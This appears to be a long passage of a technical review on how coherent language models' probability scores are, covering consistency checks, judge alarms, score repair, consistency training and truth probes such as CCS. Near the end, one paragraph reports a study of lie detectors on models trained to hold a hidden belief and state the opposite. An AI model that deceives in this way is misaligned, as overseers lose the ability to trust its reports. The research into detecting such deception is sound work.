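Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, also measure incoherence by guaranteed profit, but with different betting rules. A bettor who moves a score from *p* to *q* earns log *q* − log *p* if the claim is true, and log(1 − *q*) − log(1 − *p*) if it is false. For a claim and its negation, the largest guaranteed profit is:

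−2 log(√(t(A) × (1 − t(not-A))) + √((1 − t(A)) × t(not-A)))

This treats the same gap as worse when the scores are near 0 or 1:

| Scores for A and not-A | Profit per unit of stake | Logarithmic profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 |

Both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.1. But if the second claim scores 0.89, its negation should score 0.11, which means odds of about 8 to 1 against. The stated score of 0.01 means odds of 99 to 1 against. The logarithmic measure suits users who act on very small probabilities.

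Paleka and colleagues applied it to ten separate checks rather than to all scores together, using eight models with and without step-by-step reasoning. They then compared each forecaster's violations with its squared error on questions whose answers were known:

| Check | Correlation on prediction-market questions | Correlation on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
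| Entailment | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A positive value means that less coherent forecasters were also less accurate. Violations of the negation rule predicted accuracy poorly, since on the news questions the forecasters that violated it more were, if anything, more accurate. The best predictor was violation of the rule that the probability of A times the probability of B given A equals the probability of both A and B. There were few models, all from 2024, and Paleka and colleagues say that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more coherent and more accurate.

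Comparing answers from the *same* model avoids that problem. Potash (2026) did this in *Latent Coherence* with seven recent models, using the law of total probability. For example, a model reads a news source's track record and estimates how likely the source's latest report is to be true. In separate calls, it estimates how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the report is to be true if the source is careful and if it is careless. If these three estimates are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4, the report's probability of being true should be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, so a direct answer of 0.70 would be incoherent.

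GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest average gaps between the direct and the calculated answer, at 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. In every model, direct answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors (rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly arithmetic, because if two answers are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. A gap is still a useful warning when no answer key exists, although it doesn't show which answer is wrong.

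### Checks on a panel of judges

Disagreement between judges can also prove, without an answer key, that some of their labels are wrong. Suppose two judges label the same 100 claims as true or false and disagree about 60 of them. One judge is wrong each time they disagree, so together they have made at least 60 errors. At least one of them has therefore made 30 or more, so they can't both be 75% accurate.

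*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into an alarm. The user sets the accuracy each judge must reach. A program then checks whether all the judges could meet this requirement for each possible count of each type of correct answer. If no combination of counts allows it, the alarm goes off. The alarm can't identify which judge is at fault, and it doesn't go off when the judges share the same mistakes.

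The paper's own example doesn't work, however. GPT-4 and a group of people each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, and could choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie. The paper reports that the alarm went off for the requirement that both graders be right more than half the time on each type of verdict. But if the people's verdicts were the answer key, the people would always be right, and GPT-4 would be right in 3 of 4 cases where the first answer won, 10 of 18 where the second won, and all 3 ties. Both graders would meet the requirement, so a correctly built alarm should not go off. Both graders did fall short on at least one type of verdict when measured against the votes of human experts, but their disagreement with each other was too small to prove it.

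A single judge can be tested in a similar way if it ranks answers instead of scoring claims. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test suite of 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers twice, once in each order, giving 30 verdicts per question. The *swap test* measures the share of pairs where the preferred answer changes with the order. The *ordering test* counts the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. A judge that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X fails the ordering test even if it passes the swap test.

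Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 judges, failed the swap test on 7% of pairs when the six answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when one model had written all six. In the second case, about 4 of the 30 verdicts had to change. Human graders failed on 33% of these harder pairs, but different people saw the two orders, so that figure includes disagreement between people.

If the correct verdicts form a ranking, the ordering test gives a lower bound on the number of wrong verdicts. Across the 13 judges, both tests had rank correlations of nearly 0.9 with error rates measured against an answer key. This is good evidence for using the tests to compare judges, though it has the same weakness as other comparisons between models of different ability.

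Feng and colleagues also tried some remedies. On the harder pairs, a majority vote of three strong judges failed the swap test only slightly less often than the best of them alone (24.5% instead of 25.0%). Debates between copies of one model made results worse in most settings. Writing the grading criteria once per question and reusing them for every pair reduced swap failures by 16%. They report only consistency for these remedies, so it is unclear whether the judges also chose the better answer more often.

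### Repairing scores without retraining

The easiest repair is to ask all the questions in one request. When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 stock events together, its guaranteed profit fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. A shared request did not improve Jev's coherence. The method requires knowing all the related claims in advance, and Andrews and Sarkar measured its effect only on coherence.

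Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers helps only if the incoherence comes from noise. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five rounds 95% of the time, so averaging made little difference. Potash separated noise from lasting incoherence by asking some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26 on a log-odds scale. After removing the variation between wordings, an estimated 0.11 remained for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini, so averaging would help GLM much more.

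A program can repair incoherent scores for a claim and its negation by averaging t(A) with 1 − t(not-A). This turns 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.55 and 0.45, the pair from the accuracy argument. It always reduces the total squared error of an incoherent pair, but it can make one of the scores worse. If the claim is true, lowering its score from 0.7 to 0.55 raises the squared error on that claim from 0.09 to 0.2025. A user who sees only the claim's score is then worse off, even though the negation's score improves by more.

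*Maieutic Prompting* (2022) treated a claim as reliable only if the model gave opposite verdicts on it and its negation. This test filters out claims on which the model contradicts itself but doesn't resolve the contradictions.

For larger sets, a program can *project* the scores, which means replacing them with the nearest coherent set. If "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes, the total squared error is sure to fall. The linear program instead minimises the largest single change, which doesn't guarantee a lower error. For example, correcting 0.7 and 0.6 requires changing at least one of them by 0.15 or more, so the program could also move an unrelated score from 0.5 to 0.65 without increasing the largest change. If that unrelated claim is false, its squared error rises by 0.1725, while the pair's falls by only 0.045.

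Dragonevskiy used the linear program to project a small model's scores for 412 statements about real-world facts. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy rose from 0.527 to 0.612 on sets containing a claim and its negation, but fell from 0.500 to 0.468 on sets containing the same claim in different forms. Random guessing would get about half right, so the original scores were little or no better than guessing. The fall is small enough that it could be due to chance.

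Accuracy can fall even when squared error also falls. Suppose two versions of a true claim score 0.55 and 0.30. With a cut-off at 0.5, one verdict is right. Averaging gives both versions 0.425, so both verdicts are wrong, although the total squared error has fallen from 0.69 to 0.66.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrects each answer by asking a related question and adjusting the two forecasts until they are consistent. With GPT-4o-mini, the correction made forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. Paraphrases could still get different scores after correction, because each correction uses a new paraphrase. If a claim scores 0.5, its paraphrase 0.6 and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7, the corrected forecasts for the first two are about 0.55 and 0.65.

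Potash found that when Gemini's direct and calculated answers were far apart, the calculated answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error. Replacing direct answers with calculated ones would make all three models coherent on this rule, but it would probably make the last two less accurate.

An older approach uses a constraint solver to repair true/false verdicts. Suppose a model says a poodle is a dog and all dogs are mammals, but denies that a poodle is a mammal. The solver changes the verdicts the model seems least sure of until the set is consistent. Two early systems were BeliefBank (2021), which gave a language model a memory of its earlier answers, and ConCoRD (2022), which used an entailment classifier to find conflicts. ConCoRD was presented as improving performance as well as consistency.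 But if the model is confident about a false claim, the solver may change a correct verdict to fit it.

### Training against violations

Training a model to be accurate can also make it more coherent, but not in every respect. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning on forecasting questions reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks by 15% overall. Violations for entailed claims fell by 67%, but those for negation increased.

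Other researchers train models directly to be consistent. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models on a limited set of facts with a penalty for breaking logical rules. These models were more consistent than models that relied on external solvers. When little training data was available, they were also more factual than models fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

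Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit from the linear program as the penalty, since it needs no labels and falls to zero only when the scores are coherent. He stresses that it should supplement other training signals, because coherent probabilities can still be terrible.

Dragonevskiy tested a simplified version. His single-author preprint has not been peer reviewed, but it reports several failures as well as successes. He first argues that more training on text cannot remove one kind of incoherence. Suppose half of all writers assert a claim, mostly in formal language, and the other half deny it, mostly in informal language. If 80% of the formal texts come from those who assert it, a model that predicts text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one, even though the question's style has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

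The experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on factual questions and added a penalty whenever the scores of a claim and its negation did not sum to 1, or a claim's score changed between a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English. With this penalty alone, two of four training runs collapsed, and the models' answers to simple reasoning questions were no better than chance. Some models had learned to give every claim a score of 0.5, while others gave extreme scores that were consistent with each other but not with the facts.

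Dragonevskiy then added a *calibration anchor*, a squared-error penalty on claims whose truth is known. The table shows the average results of repeated runs, measured as guaranteed profit on claims that were not used in training:

| Training | Claim and negation | Russian and English forms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and calibration anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 |
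| Facts, anchor and incoherence penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The full method reduced violations of negation complementarity by a factor of almost 200 compared with training on facts only. The anchor alone reduced them by a factor of 2.4, because it teaches the model the right score for both a claim and its negation. In absolute terms, the anchor accounts for more than half of the improvement (0.164 of about 0.281). The anchor gave no improvement on the two question forms, so the gain there came from the incoherence penalty.

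Accuracy on new facts was 0.848 with the full method and 0.832 with training on facts only. The difference is within the variation between runs, so the penalty improved consistency without measurably improving accuracy. Training on facts only raised accuracy from 0.553 to 0.832 but made the scores for claims and their negations slightly less coherent, much as the forecasting training had made scores less consistent under negation.

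The method also worked on a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, and largely carried over to a way of expressing negation that was not in the training data. On a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, one of four runs fell to near-chance accuracy on facts. Weakening the incoherence penalty or strengthening the anchor prevented this in four further runs, but that is too few to show that the problem is solved.

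## Can a scorer meet every requirement and still fail to track truth?

A scorer can meet every requirement and still fail to track truth, because the requirements only relate scores to each other. Perfectly coherent scorers that are useless or wrong are easy to construct. When researchers used coherence to look for truth inside language models, they sometimes found something else, such as a random word at the end of the prompt.

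### Coherent scorers that fail

An entailment classifier could give each of its three labels a score of 1/3 and each label's negation 2/3, regardless of the text. These scores would be coherent, and they would be calibrated if each label were correct for a third of the items, but they would give no information about which label is correct for any particular item.

Other coherent scorers are confidently wrong, because coherence does not require scores to match the facts. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, but in a novel it opened in 1934. A scorer could fill the gaps in the novel's story in some consistent way, then give 1 to every claim that holds in the story and 0 to every other claim. "The bridge opened in 1934" then scores 1, its negation scores 0, everything it entails scores 1, and so does "it is true that the bridge opened in 1934". Twenty unrelated claims have 1,048,576 true/false combinations.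 Each corresponds to a coherent scorer, and only one of these scorers is right about all 20 claims.

The same can happen with graded scores. Someone who has misread a plaque might give scores of 0.50 to "the bridge opened in May 1934", 0.90 to "the bridge opened in 1934" and 0.97 to "the bridge opened in the 1930s". A scorer that reported this person's opinions would pass every test while giving the correct year a score of at most 0.07.

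An incoherent scorer can be more accurate than a coherent one. If a claim is true, scores of 0.9 for the claim and 0.2 for its negation have a total squared error of 0.05, although they add up to 1.1. Scores of 0 for the claim and 1 for its negation are coherent but have an error of 2. The accuracy argument shows only that every incoherent set of scores has *some* coherent alternative that is more accurate whichever claims are true.

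### What entailment can detect and negation cannot

A developer might mix up the outputs for "true" and "false", so that the scorer returns s(A) = 1 − t(A), where t is a coherent score. Two lines show which test reveals the mistake:

1. s(A) + s(not-A) = 2 − (t(A) + t(not-A)) = 1.
2. If A entails B and t(A) < t(B), then s(A) = 1 − t(A) > 1 − t(B) = s(B).

The reversed scores still satisfy negation complementarity (line 1), but they violate entailment monotonicity wherever the original score rises from premise to conclusion (line 2). For example, if "the bridge opened in May 1932" scores 0.5 and "the bridge opened in 1932" scores 0.7, the reversed scores are 0.5 and 0.3. Negation treats truth and falsity symmetrically, but entailment does not, because a true premise guarantees a true conclusion while a false premise does not guarantee a false conclusion.

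The test can detect a reversed scorer only if the original score rises in at least one pair. A scorer that returns 0.5 for everything stays the same when reversed, so no test can detect the reversal. A reversal can also be detected with three exclusive labels, because their reversed scores add up to 2 instead of 1.

The entailment requirement catches a scorer that reverses the score of every claim, but not one that gets the basic facts wrong and works out the combinations correctly. Suppose a ferry runs on Sundays but does not carry cars. Reversed scores give 1 to "the ferry runs on Sundays and carries cars" and 0 to "the ferry runs on Sundays", which violates the requirement because the first claim entails the second. A scorer that gets both basic facts wrong but combines them correctly gives 0 to "the ferry runs on Sundays", 1 to "the ferry carries cars", and 0 to the claim that both are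 true. These scores are coherent, so logical tests cannot show that they are wrong.

### Searching for truth with a negation rule

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), the best-known attempt to use coherence in this way. The researchers wanted to find out, without an answer key, what a model has learned about a question even when its answer is false. They reasoned that truth must satisfy consistency rules that few other features inside a model are likely to satisfy.

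Their method trains a truth probe as follows:

1. Turn each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the language model on both texts and record its activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts. This is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting which word came last.
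4. Train a probe that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Training minimises a penalty, or *loss*, averaged over all the pairs.

With p₊ as the score of the "yes" text and p₋ as the score of the "no" text, the loss for one pair is:

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term expresses negation complementarity, since it is zero only when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by scoring everything 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither score is near 0.

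| p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that the second term rewards extreme scores however uncertain the model is. A probe always lowers its loss by moving its scores for a statement and its negation from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.99 and 0.01. The scores can therefore show at best which way the model leans, not how strongly.

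The last two rows of the table show another gap. Their losses are equal, so the loss does not determine whether a high score means "true" or "false", and a negation test cannot detect the reversal. Burns and his co-authors describe a way to determine this with compound statements. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one is true and the other false, so the statement that both are true must be false, and the group containing it is the "false" group. This works only if the model also represents the truth of compound statements. In their own evaluation, they used the simpler method of trying both labellings on each test set and reporting the more accurate one. That method requires an answer key, and the accuracy it reports cannot fall below 50%.

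They tested six language models, all now old, on ten collections of questions. The averages leave out one model that developers had trained on nine of the ten collections:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model | 62.8% |
| Asking the model, with a cut-off that splits its answers evenly | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| A probe trained with correct labels | 83.7% |

Probes trained on one kind of task often worked on another. After training on product reviews alone, CCS averaged 71.8% across the collections. This transfer is the study's best evidence that the probes had found something like truth, since a quirk of the product reviews would hardly help with questions about a story or a text passage.

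Another test put absurd answers in front of the questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have represented some correct answers that it did not output. However, putting correct answers in front of the questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual text rather than from the false answers.

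Burns and colleagues also tried a method without a negation rule. It takes the difference between the activations of the two texts in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. It reached 70.1% accuracy, only about one percentage point below CCS, which suggests that coherence contributed little to CCS's results.

### Any yes/no feature can satisfy the rule

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth at all. Take any feature *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe give the "yes" text a score of *h* and the "no" text a score of 1 − *h*. Then:

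- The first term is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0.
- The second term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because one of the two numbers is 0.

"Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so this probe answers "yes". It has the lowest possible loss although it ignores what the question means.

A second theorem covers probes with graded scores. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing both scores for each question, p₊ and p₋, with 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋ reverses the probe's answers to exactly those questions. The loss stays the same, provided its second term treats scores near 0 and near 1 alike, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues made to the original formula. Reversing the scores of all claims would violate entailment monotonicity, but CCS doesn't test for this because it checks each question separately.

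The theorems show that such probes exist but don't show that training finds them. A probe that computes a weighted sum of activations can detect an even number of letters only if the model represents that. What CCS finds in practice depends on which features are prominent in the activations, so finding out required experiments.

### Bananas and Alice

In the first experiment, the questions asked whether film reviews were positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Probes that differed only in their random starting values learned different features.

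Both texts in a pair end with the same word, but the probe has to give them opposite scores. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that a probe can still depend on that word because a model may represent *combinations* of features. One such combination is whether a text has either "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". Exactly one text in every pair has this combined feature, so a probe that detects it satisfies the negation rule perfectly.

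Real datasets don't have the word "banana" added to questions at random, so the next experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, then stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned version of another model, T5, the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar effect.

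In a third experiment, the model had to identify the topic of a text, and Alice's opinion was only implied. The examples in the prompt showed her answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and did well on other topics. The methods without a negation rule mostly gave the right answer. The instruction-trained T5 was accurate throughout. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models.

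Farquhar and colleagues draw the general conclusion from these results that adding more consistency rules may not stop a probe from reporting somebody else's opinion. They argue that a language model trained on internet text benefits from representing what various people believe, including political groups, adherents of superstitions and famous individuals, and that these beliefs are roughly coherent too. Burns had suggested that there might be only a few features this coherent, so one could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because models can represent a great many features.

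The experiments support the general conclusion less directly than they seem to. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes in Alice's case may have detected only whether the word in her stated view matched the word at the end of the text, rather than her opinion. A wider set of coherence tests would also catch the probe that detects bananas, because adding "Banana" to a text does not change whether the review is positive and so should not change the score. A scorer that reports the views of a consistent but mistaken person is a harder problem because it passes every possible coherence test. In this case, the conclusion rests more on logic than on the experiments.

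### Removing the distractions

Laurito and colleagues replied to the banana experiment with a method they call cluster normalisation:

1. Average the activations of the two texts in each pair. Whatever distinguishes the true text from the false one largely cancels out, while anything the two share, such as the word "Banana", remains.
2. Group the pairs whose averages are similar. The "Banana" pairs and the "Shed" pairs end up in different groups.
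3. Within each group, subtract the average of the "positive" texts from each "positive" text, and do the same for the "negative" texts.
4. Train the probe as before.

When the prompts contained distracting words, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77. The method without a negation rule improved from 0.51 to 0.81, and a probe trained with correct labels reached 0.94.

This real improvement came from removing features that the two texts share, which is how cluster normalisation works, and not from stricter coherence. The negation rule stayed the same, and the method that ignores it gained even more. Laurito and colleagues say that cluster normalisation does not solve the problem of telling knowledge from simulated knowledge, such as what a model represents about a character's views.

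### Do truth probes work on negated and compound statements?

Probes trained with correct labels avoid finding an arbitrary feature, but they can still find one that matches truth only on the training statements. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained such probes on simple statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They tested each probe on one subject after training it on the other five. The accuracy was impressive, but the statements contained hardly any negations.

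Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and tested them on negated statements such as "the earth doesn't orbit the sun". Each range covers three layers, the successive stages of computation from which one can take activations:

| Test statements | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
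| Negated statements, after extra training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

For the last row, they trained the probes on the original versions of the test statements and on negated statements about the other subject. The probes tested on negated facts were therefore trained on the original facts, with labels, and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes still did little better than chance.

These accuracy figures also imply that the probes violated negation complementarity. If a probe gives a statement and its negation opposite verdicts, it is right about both or wrong about both. A difference in accuracy between the original and the negated statements can therefore come only from pairs in which both statements got the same verdict. In the fourth layer from the end, accuracy was 82.1% on facts and 37.3% on negated facts. If the negated statements were typical of the whole collection, the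 probe gave a statement and its negation the same verdict in at least about 45% of cases.

CCS enforces the negation rule, but its probes can follow that rule without tracking truth. Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on pairs of simple statements and their negations. The probes reached a very low loss, between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was 50% to 57%, where 50% is the minimum. In two of the three layers, most probes had learned to detect the word "not". They gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 or 0.99 and negated ones 0.04 or 0.01, although subtracting the averages should have hidden this difference.

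A detector for the word "not" passes a negation test almost perfectly. An entailment test would expose it, but only with pairs that mix affirmative and negated sentences. For example, "the bridge opened in 1932" entails "the bridge did not open in 1934", but the detector scores the first near 1 and the second near 0. Pairs without "not", such as "the animal is a flea" and "the animal is an insect", would not expose it because it scores both sentences near 1.

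Later evidence suggests that a probe may have to use different directions or layers for different kinds of statement. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, discuss work by Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction in the activations that separates true from false statements about cities can differ between affirmative and negated statements. For statements that combined more parts with words like "and", probes also worked better in later layers, which would make sense if a model evaluates the parts before combining the results.

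The results also depend on the model. In the original experiments, CCS reached 82.1% on UnifiedQA but 61.7% on GPT-J, the only one of the six models tested with the same basic design as LLaMA. Failures on LLaMA 30b from 2023 are therefore weak evidence about how probes would do on current models, but they do show that a probe can be highly accurate on plain statements and still fail on negated ones.

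### Popular opinion as a coherent score

Levinstein and Herrmann also give a general argument that coherence cannot isolate truth. A claim either is both true and commonly believed or it isn't, so the probabilities of these two cases add up to 1. The same holds if "commonly believed" is replaced with any other property of sentences. They conclude that a probe could satisfy the coherence rules by detecting "true and commonly believed" instead of truth.

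The equation is correct, but a negation test instead compares the probability that A is true and commonly believed with the probability that *not-A* is true and commonly believed. If A states the opening date of an obscure bridge, hardly anyone has an opinion about it, so both probabilities are close to 0 and the probe fails the test. A probe for this property could pass only if it applied different rules to affirmative and negated sentences.

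A small change produces an example that does work. Suppose 1,000 people each have a definite and consistent view about every claim in a batch, and a scorer returns the share of people who believe a claim. Each person's views form one of the possible true/false combinations, so the scores are a weighted average of such combinations and meet all the requirements. (Counting majorities would not work, because a majority can believe A and a majority can believe B while only a minority believes both.)

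This scorer is more troublesome than one that tracks the contents of a novel, because it will usually be right about capital cities and chemical elements, so testers who check it against settled facts might conclude that it tracks truth.

### Four standards for a representation of truth

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what, besides coherence, would justify saying that something inside a language model represents its beliefs. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

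**Accuracy** requires the scores to be mostly right on questions where the tester knows the answer and the model has probably learned it. This rules out the novel and the constant score of 1/3. But testers can use only settled, unambiguous claims, which excludes questions such as whether humans have free will or whether string theory is correct. On settled claims, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to verify online.

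Coherence requires the scores to be consistent across negations, combinations and rewordings. The method also has to work on compound statements, so if it can score "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should be able to score the claim that both are true. Testing coherence needs no answer key, so testers can include claims that nobody can check, such as "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even".

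**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading the score to work across subjects. If a high value means "true" for claims about cities and "false" for claims about numbers, the representation fails. Meeting this requirement would justify trusting a probe on subjects without an answer key. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt it for practical reasons, since a model might track truth piecemeal, which would be of little use to anyone trying to read it. They regard the results on affirmative and negated statements about cities as weak evidence that current models do not meet the requirement.

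**Use** requires that the model rely on the representation when it produces text. A tester can check this by altering the activations. In their hypothetical example, someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and the tester shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it used the representation. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler version, checking whether such changes affected a model's verdicts of "true" and "false". No comprehensive test exists, because nobody knows in general how a model's representations lead to its text.

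These are standards for belief, and a truth scorer does not need all of them. Levinstein and Herrmann describe a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster gets accurate scores by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those scores or use them when he buys shares. A probe could be accurate in the same way. Such a probe is acceptable for checking whether claims are true, as long as it stays accurate, but not for checking whether a model is lying.

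Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors: two kinds of activation probe, a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers, and a judge that reads the model's written reasoning. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. The probes and the classifier did much worse on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite. Only the judge remained strong, with an average accuracy of 0.82 across lies and honest answers, partly because the study had also used the models' reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

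Even together, the four standards may not rule out the scorer that reports popular opinion. It is accurate on settled facts, coherent, and uniform across subjects. It might also meet the standard of use, because relying on what people believe helps a model predict what they write. The obvious way to detect it is to test its accuracy on claims that many people get wrong but whose truth is known.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a test of this kind with TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. Both CCS and the methods without a negation rule did poorly on Chinchilla with a plain prompt, but did better when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally and not fall for common myths. A probe that tracks truth shouldn't need this instruction, so the probes may have been following whatever point of view the prompt suggested. But the instruction may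 also have made the model evaluate the answers more carefully. Burns and colleagues had already warned that their method works only if a model actively evaluates whether a text is true, and that it isn't clear when models do this.
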